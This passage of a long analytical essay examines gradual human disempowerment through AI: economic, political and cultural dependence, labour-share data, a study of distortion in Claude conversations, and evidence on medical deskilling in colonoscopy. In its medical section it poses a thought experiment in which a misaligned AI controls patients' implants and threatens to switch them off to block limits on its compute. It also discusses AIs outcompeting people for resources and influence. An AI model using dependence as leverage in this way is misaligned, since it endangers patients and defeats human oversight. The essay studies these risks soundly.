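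The two kinds of lock-in could combine. A world power that trained an AGI to enforce the values of its time would preserve any false beliefs those values depended on, and chatbots might already have made those beliefs nearly universal. Without such enforcement, people could still change their minds, switch to another source or stop trusting the chatbots.

Experiments would provide better evidence. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, so that researchers could separate the chatbot's influence from other changes over time. If the researchers later restored the ordinary answers and kept following the same people, they could also measure how much of any effect wore off.

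## Economic and political dependence on AI

People could gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it, whereas a lock-in lasting thousands of years would need an institution built to preserve it. The loss could happen because firms, governments and individuals each hand work to AI that does it better or for less money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this process and argue that steady improvement in AI, with no sudden leap in ability, could be enough to make the loss permanent.

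### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, states and cultures provide much of what people want, although not fairly or in every case. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that people deliberately control these systems by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on human work and thought. A government that starved its whole population would have no taxpayers or soldiers left, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out.

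This need for people has never been enough to make societies just. Regimes that depended on human labour have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But that dependence did limit how long a system could fail to meet basic needs before it collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Earlier machines still left mental work for people to do. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide which sums to do and how to interpret the answers, so people could move on to that work. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave displaced workers with no harder task to move to.

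### Wages and spending

A café sells coffee because its customers can pay for it, and most of them earn their money by working. The farmers, drivers and baristas who supply the coffee also work mainly for pay. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at around 60%. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

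A firm that kept its human staff would risk losing to rivals that replaced theirs with AI. Companies can copy an AI by adding computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules on wages and safety, few of which apply to AI. Expecting automation can speed it up. If students and employers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, the skill declines early and people become more dependent on AI. Some researchers fear this could happen to doctors' clinical skills.

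In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people stay rich but matter less and less to the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 90 of them. After a long AI boom, it produces 10,000 and people receive 180. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to under 2%, and most firms now serve other customers, such as AI-run companies that buy computers and power.

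In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous. For example, a household might earn 100 and spend 40 on food, housing and energy. If its income rises to 150 but AI companies bid up the price of land and power until the same basics cost 200, the household can no longer afford them, even if entertainment is almost free.

Rising wages would not rule out either outcome. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones, so people who looked only at their pay would notice the problem very late.

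Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live comfortably on shares, welfare payments or a basic income instead of wages, but doubt that they would stay in charge. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports their claim that wealth does not guarantee influence, but it is weaker evidence that all human owners could lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost it to other people.

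### Taxes, soldiers and officials

States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed governments to be more responsive. A state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate people and give them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

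The tax link weakens as income moves from workers to owners of machines. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, give a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* is an elasticity that measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. For illustration, if *ε* is 1 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5% of GDP. It falls to about 9% if capital receives 90%, and to about 1% if capital receives 99%. A government in that position would have to rely on other taxes, most obviously taxes on AI companies or their customers.

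Police and soldiers can refuse orders or stage a coup, which gives people another source of influence over the state. Automating these forces would remove it. A dictator might automate the army to escape this risk, but an elected government could do the same for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a neighbouring country. AI surveillance could also let a state stop protests before they begin.

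Elections might continue throughout. Politicians could still formally make decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might need their own AI to understand the rules they live under. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve, so voters would have little reason to object until they wanted something the system wasn't providing.

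### Culture made by machines

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs and values as well as art. They treat ideas as competitors that spread when people adopt and repeat them. A harmful idea can spread for a long time, but a community that it damages badly enough will tend to lose out to others, which limits the idea's spread. That limit would not apply to an idea that AIs could create, choose and pass on to each other, so it could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

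An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people spread the behaviour because it entertained or alarmed them. Companies also changed their products to suppress it, so it was not beyond human control.

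Most of the change could be pleasant. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, those who refuse to use it may be cut off. Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools for making and sharing traditional art but are marginal in the countries around them.

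### How one loss leads to another

If wages collapse, voters could demand that the state share out the profits from AI. That would feed people, but the state, which used to need their taxes, would gain power over everyone by paying their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues call this use of one system to repair another "shifting the burden", because people would rely on the state staying responsive just as it lost its reasons to be.

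AI's influence on culture is also hard to limit without creating other political risks. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they read and hear. More direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but would also make it more vulnerable to whatever was shaping their opinions.

Companies can turn economic power into political and cultural power. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing workers with AI would have similar reasons to fund friendly politicians and campaigns, and their profits would grow as they replaced more workers. Workers who might organise against them would have less money and less power to strike.

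These links are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong they are. The same links could also help people, since voters who lost their jobs might elect a government that limited automation while their votes still counted. Whether the losses worsen each other or provoke a correction depends on timing, which they do not settle.

### Where the misalignment is

Gradual disempowerment, unlike an AI takeover, could happen without a culprit or a single defining event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, leaving people unable to afford to survive. Much of the protection would therefore have to come after companies have built the AI, through how societies adopt it and support people who lose work.

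AIs could harm people collectively even if each did exactly what its owner asked and none was misaligned in the usual sense. For example, a company's AI might buy land for data centres because that is profitable, a ministry's AI might draft rules that attract such companies because it was told to raise revenue, and a media firm's AI might keep viewers watching. Together, they could make housing unaffordable and leave voters too distracted to do much about it.

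Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AIs. They call an economy aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They conclude that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because a collection of obedient AIs can gradually stop serving human interests.

If AIs obey their owners, however, the owners still hold power, and the result might be rule by a few people. Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners could lose control, because AIs would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and a company that insisted on close supervision would fall behind. Some AIs might in effect come to own themselves. Ordinary misalignment could also do more damage in such a world, because people would already have given authority to AIs with slightly wrong goals.

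### States that live on oil

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another natural resource instead of its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues connect this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to end up with poor populations and bad governments. Governments that came to rely on taxes from AI might similarly lose their reasons to look after citizens.

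Oil does not have this effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Botswana has earned much of its income from diamonds and has held regular elections since independence. Bad government can also cause dependence on oil, because a country whose rulers have ruined its other industries may have nothing else to sell. A simple comparison of oil states with other countries will then overstate the damage that oil does.

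The curse also takes different forms. Irwin and colleagues are wrong that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim they also make about Venezuela. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent heavily on jobs, subsidies and public services, but their citizens have little say over who governs them. The two monarchies therefore fit relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, and they suggest that a government can keep people comfortable for decades without depending much on their taxes.

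AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil has. Oil states still need people to staff their offices, police their streets and fight their wars, even if some come from abroad. Norway also taxes a large workforce. No oil state has been able to do without human labour, so none shows how a government would behave if it could.

Many countries might not receive the revenue from taxing AI profits. The leading AI companies and most of the advanced chips are in a few rich countries, so a country that imported its AI could lose the taxes on its workers' wages without gaining any profits to tax. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a "token tax", a surcharge on tokens bought for final use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, wherever the computers were.

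Such a tax would help pay for public services, but it would not by itself restore citizens' leverage over the state. It might preserve a little of that leverage if people had their own incomes to spend on AI. If their money came from the government, the government would only be taxing its own payments. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions need to be in place before the new revenue arrives, and Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass legislation while they still have a reason to do so.

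### What labour's share of income shows

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from producing goods and services. Workers' share is on track to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

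Another official measure has moved the same way, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two percentages come from different calculations, so the gap between them does not mean that labour's share fell by three points in one quarter.

Both figures are what one would expect early in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but other causes could produce the same figures. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that labour's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Companies could not have replaced many workers with language models until more than twenty years later, so AI may have added to the recent fall but cannot have started the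 decline. In an earlier speech, summarised by investingLive, Barr saw little evidence so far that AI was driving up unemployment.

A smaller share does not mean lower pay. If the economy grows by 10% and pay by 5%, workers earn more but their share still falls. International Business Times makes this point and says that corporate profits have been growing considerably faster than pay. Much of that profit belongs to people, including workers who own stock through their pensions. The 49.6% figure also leaves out most of what self-employed people earn.

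A long decline would not have to be permanent either. Irwin and colleagues give the example of Britain from about 1790 to 1830, when wages stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. Workers later found jobs in the new factories. Forty years is most of a working life, however, so an eventual recovery is little comfort to those who live through such a period.

Labour's share is a limited measure of disempowerment, mainly because it measures income rather than influence. A government could be responsive to its citizens even if labour's share were low, and people could simply do what their AI advisers recommend while still earning a high share. Kulveit and colleagues would like statisticians to count AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make, how much money AIs spend without supervision, how much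 of the content people consume comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex to understand.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

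They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. An AI can contribute in three corresponding ways:

- In reality distortion, it encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are part of a conspiracy.
- In value judgement distortion, the user leaves moral questions to the AI, such as whether a partner is "toxic" or whether the user is a good person.
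- In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

The study covered about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

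A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values or does afterwards. The ratings therefore measure the *potential* for distortion, and not how often distortion happened. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 |

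Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that some users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% showed signs of action distortion. Some users told Claude that they regretted sending messages it had written. The true figures are probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

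Users mostly asked for this kind of help, wanting to know what to say or who was right, and seldom disputed the answer. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. A company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The model of human preferences that Anthropic uses in training neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much in a test on 360 artificial prompts.

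The rates are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion it found. The study also covers only one week and one company's product, and it examines conversations in isolation, so it could not follow anyone over time.

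In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

Sharma and colleagues connect their results to gradual disempowerment by considering people who work in teams with AI. Before people have to compete with independent AIs, they will probably have to compete with other people who use AI. If these human-AI teams get more done than people working alone, but the human members let the AI make the judgements, the teams would win business and influence, and more of society's important work would stop reflecting what people value. Sharma and colleagues add that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is more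 permanent and structural than anything they measured themselves.

The study does not yet support that link well, because it found the least potential for distortion in some of the main kinds of paid work. It found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Its definition of situational disempowerment also leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A person who lost their job and all political influence to AI would not count as disempowered if they still saw the world accurately and acted on their own values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it for one of those things.

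### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual harm from AI leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He singles out *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds plenty of positive feedback in both, in which one harm makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows or reverses it. He writes that people in these scenarios become something like static onlookers.

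English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Organised resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

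Jedlička expects people to divide into camps. Those who earn their living from AI might defend it, while those who lost work or freedom to it might form a movement against it. He doubts that disempowerment would take the same form everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies. He also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a "social singularity", a social upheaval that changes or stops AI's development.

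Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not. They quote other researchers' conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". They allow that some people may resist, but assume that resistance will fail.

That argument is strong when applied to a single company. If one bank keeps its human staff at great expense and the others do not, customers will move and the bank may close. The argument is weaker against a law that binds every bank in the country because, provided that the law works, no bank can gain an advantage by replacing its staff. Jedlička's case therefore depends heavily on unions and governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to evade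 it, and regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps.

Competition between countries is harder to stop, but its effects build slowly. Suppose one country restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, while a rival with an equally large economy does not restrict it and grows by 5%. The rival's economy would be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years and more than four times as large after 50. The first country would still be richer than before, and many small countries live safely beside much larger ones, but it would be in danger if the rival turned its economic lead into military power. Kulveit and colleagues say that protection against this would depend on international agreement, which would have to last for as long as countries were tempted to abandon it.

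The historical examples support both sides of the argument. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people resist, but Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of their actions were often short-lived. A government with automated forces would not need human soldiers to suppress a revolt, as the British government did. A failed revolt could also speed up disempowerment by giving the government a reason to automate its police sooner.

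Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that suppressing the unrest could strengthen the existing order. His criticism mainly weakens the idea of a smooth, uninterrupted decline. It is less useful for predicting where the decline would end, because that depends on whether people act while their work, taxes and cooperation still give them power.

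### Unemployment and extinction

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) objects to treating unemployment and extinction as separate issues, one for practical people and the other for those who worry about science fiction. She argues that both follow from building AI agents that are better than people at everything, act on their own and pursue the wrong goals.

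Such agents might kill everyone in a single operation, but they could also disempower people gradually by outcompeting them. People ordinarily get what they want by earning and investing money, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. AIs that were better at all of these would take over the resources and influence that people need to live. Losing paid work would be only the most visible part of this change. Grace finds it implausible that people could be too incompetent to employ and still do well in politics and debate.

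She expects that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be enormous and painful, but humanity would probably survive. People could lose their jobs without going extinct if AIs cared about them in the right way. An AI could also kill everyone while they still had jobs.

It is less certain than she suggests that people who lose their work would lose everything else. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians take care not to offend them. Working people maintain the laws and institutions that give retired people this influence, partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs would not expect to grow old. Whether they upheld people's rights would depend on their goals, or on the goals of whoever controlled them.

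Grace's argument assumes that AIs have agendas of their own, while that of Kulveit and colleagues applies even if every AI follows instructions. Either scenario can end in extinction, since people who cannot compete for land, energy and food may not survive. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through a gradual transfer of control at 50%, in addition to other dangers from AI. He expected the deaths to come from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict, as automated industries became able to sustain themselves without people.

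If Grace is right, a government cannot deal with unemployment now and leave the larger danger for later. But a policy that deals with unemployment may not reduce that danger. A generous basic income would protect people who lost their jobs, but they would then depend on the state and companies to keep paying for it even after those institutions no longer needed them.

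## Medical dependence on AI

Patients who depend on AI could die, some within hours of a failure, whereas workers and governments that depend on it stand to lose income and influence. Medicine also has the most direct evidence on whether skilled people get worse at their jobs after working with AI, although that evidence is weaker than headlines suggest.

### How help could turn into dependence

Dependence could begin with deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. A doctor who lets an AI read a scan saves time and may get a better answer, so each decision to delegate is reasonable, but the doctor gets less practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, treats this as fairly easy to fix in principle, because the doctor once had the skill and can start practising again.

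That remedy doesn't help people who never had the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for what happens when trainees skip the struggle of making their own diagnoses and so never learn to make them well. If doctors were trained this way for a generation, those who could have taught the old methods would retire.

A health service can also become dependent on AI without any doctor losing skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%. If a service reduced its staff to match and the AI then stopped working, it would have only 56% of the readers it needed.

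Dependence would deepen if only AI could design or monitor some treatments. A future implant might adjust a mixture of drugs every minute, using a model so complex that no doctor could follow it or take over, even with practice. Withdrawing the AI would then end the treatment, and patients would die unless an older treatment was still available and someone knew how to give it. This dependence could develop without anyone planning it, through steps that might each have saved lives.

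Medicine has lost skills before without disaster. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a meeting where the surgeon Nabil Chehade said he used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. His example is less reassuring about dependence, since those surgeons now need their equipment more than their predecessors did. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same meeting that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

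### Dependence as leverage

Everything described so far could happen with AI that has no goals of its own. A misaligned AI might also exploit dependence on purpose. If one AI controlled the implants of a hundred million patients, it could threaten to switch the implants off to stop governments from limiting its computing power. It could also prepare for years beforehand by recommending treatments that only it could manage, and each recommendation might be good medicine.

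This is a thought experiment, and no AI is known to have done anything like it. Even the general evidence that AIs would seek power against people's wishes is unsettled. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

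An AI's threat to let patients die would work only if nobody else could keep them alive, so its leverage would come from the hospital's passive dependence on it. A hospital that kept a second supplier or a manual method would be safer from both blackmail and ordinary breakdowns. Making the AI trustworthy would remove the danger of blackmail, but the hospital would be just as helpless if a power cut shut the AI down.

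### Four clinics in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

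*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

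| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 28.4 − 22.4 = 6.0 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, take the standard error of the difference:

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.0229, or 2.29 points

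The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This calculation ignores differences between patients and treats the colonoscopies as unrelated, although the same doctors did many of them. Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and allowed for differences between doctors. It estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced, with an interval from 11% to 47%.

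The last row of the table shows that detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived. It should have been higher if AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed. The gap could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.3 to 7.5 points. Otherwise, either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else lowered detection throughout the second period.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the cause

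A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at about the same time. In Poland, the national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

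The patients changed too. More of them were men, which should have raised detection, and they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which strongly affects what they find. She adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period.

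The fall was also very uneven. These rates for the four centres come from the counts in the study:

| Centre | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the overall rate still falls, from 24.7% to 20.2%, but the 95% interval for the change includes zero. Dismissing the result by dropping the worst centre after seeing the data would be unfair, but a finding about medicine in general should not depend so heavily on one clinic.

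*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) doubts that the doctors really lost skill, because neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The point about the average is weak. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is close to the relative fall in the main measure, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance. The point about advanced adenomas is stronger, because their number hardly changed. Doctors also found eight cancers after the AI arrived, compared with six before. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see. If the loss of skill was real, it mostly affected the detection of small growths, many of which would never have become dangerous.

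In a letter to the journal, published under the study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the intestine and deciding what to do next. They thought this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

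In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also repeated the suggestion that many trials may overestimate how much AI helps. These trials compare colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it by doctors who use it on other days, and those doctors may have become worse without it.

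A stronger study would introduce AI at some randomly chosen centres, then measure unaided detection at all the centres over the same months. A change in screening policy would affect both groups, so a larger fall at the centres with AI would be much better evidence of deskilling.

### Later studies of lost skill

The closest follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate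 differed significantly from its first.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the ratio was 0.69, if the two measures are comparable. But the AI did not improve these doctors' results while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little to unlearn. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might wear off once the AI is gone.

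A Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years supports the same conclusion. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving when they worked without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. If skill had declined at a constant rate, a 21% loss in three months would have become about 61% after a year, and the study found no loss close to that size. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a smaller loss.

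In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suspected a different danger, that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. They pointed to the Japanese data, in which doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and only 0.7% with it. The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that lesions averaging two centimetres across are hard to miss with or without AI. They attributed the gap to unrecorded differences between the patients.

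Evidence from other kinds of medicine is scarce. Sánchez searched four databases in mid-2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and classed it as an early signal. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no such evidence for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. In radiotherapy, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who became less practised at planning treatment by hand, and a physicist who sometimes doubted their own judgement even when they disagreed with the AI. These accounts help show how dependence feels to staff, but they cannot establish how common it is.

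*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence can become irreversible. It chooses a forgetting rate to reproduce the Polish decline and does the same for three other fields, with rates that differ by a factor of about 25. This is a weak test of the model, because almost any model of forgetting could be fitted to a decline that has already happened. The Polish study also did not follow the doctors long enough to learn whether their skill came back.

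### Evidence that AI improves care

Refusing to use AI would also harm patients. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of that gap could arise because doctors in the comparison groups had lost skill through using AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which detection improved at 42 randomly selected facilities with AI, which the researchers compared with 97 control facilities. This partly addresses the concern, because doctors at separate control sites are less likely to have lost skill in this way.

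In a 2026 trial at expert centres, however, AI did not significantly improve adenoma detection in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. Finding more adenomas is also only a step towards preventing deaths. HMP Global Learning Network reports on a study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six months and three years after a colonoscopy done once AI was introduced, compared with 0.21% before. This result favours AI, but as in the Polish comparison, other things may have changed between the two periods.

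The Swedish breast-screening trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than with standard reading (1.76 per 1,000), so the higher detection rate did not come with more missed cancers.

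### From lost skill to catastrophe

If adenoma detection rates fell by six percentage points for every colonoscopist in the world, about 60 more patients in every thousand would have an undetected adenoma. Some of them would later die of cancer. That would be a serious public health failure, but a catastrophe would require several further conditions.

For medical dependence on AI to harm humanity as a whole, it would have to extend across most of medicine in most countries. Current studies cover a few tasks, mostly in rich countries, and Sánchez found no eligible study from Latin America. AI is spreading quickly, but there is no evidence yet of global dependence.

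Many hospitals would also have to fail together, which has a partial precedent. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the cases. Individual doctors could not see the problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Doctors may also fail to catch what an AI misses. In a small experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British readers of breast scans typically found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had overlooked them. A fault in one widely used product could therefore harm patients in many places at once. An outage would be easier to notice, and Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack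 could cause one.

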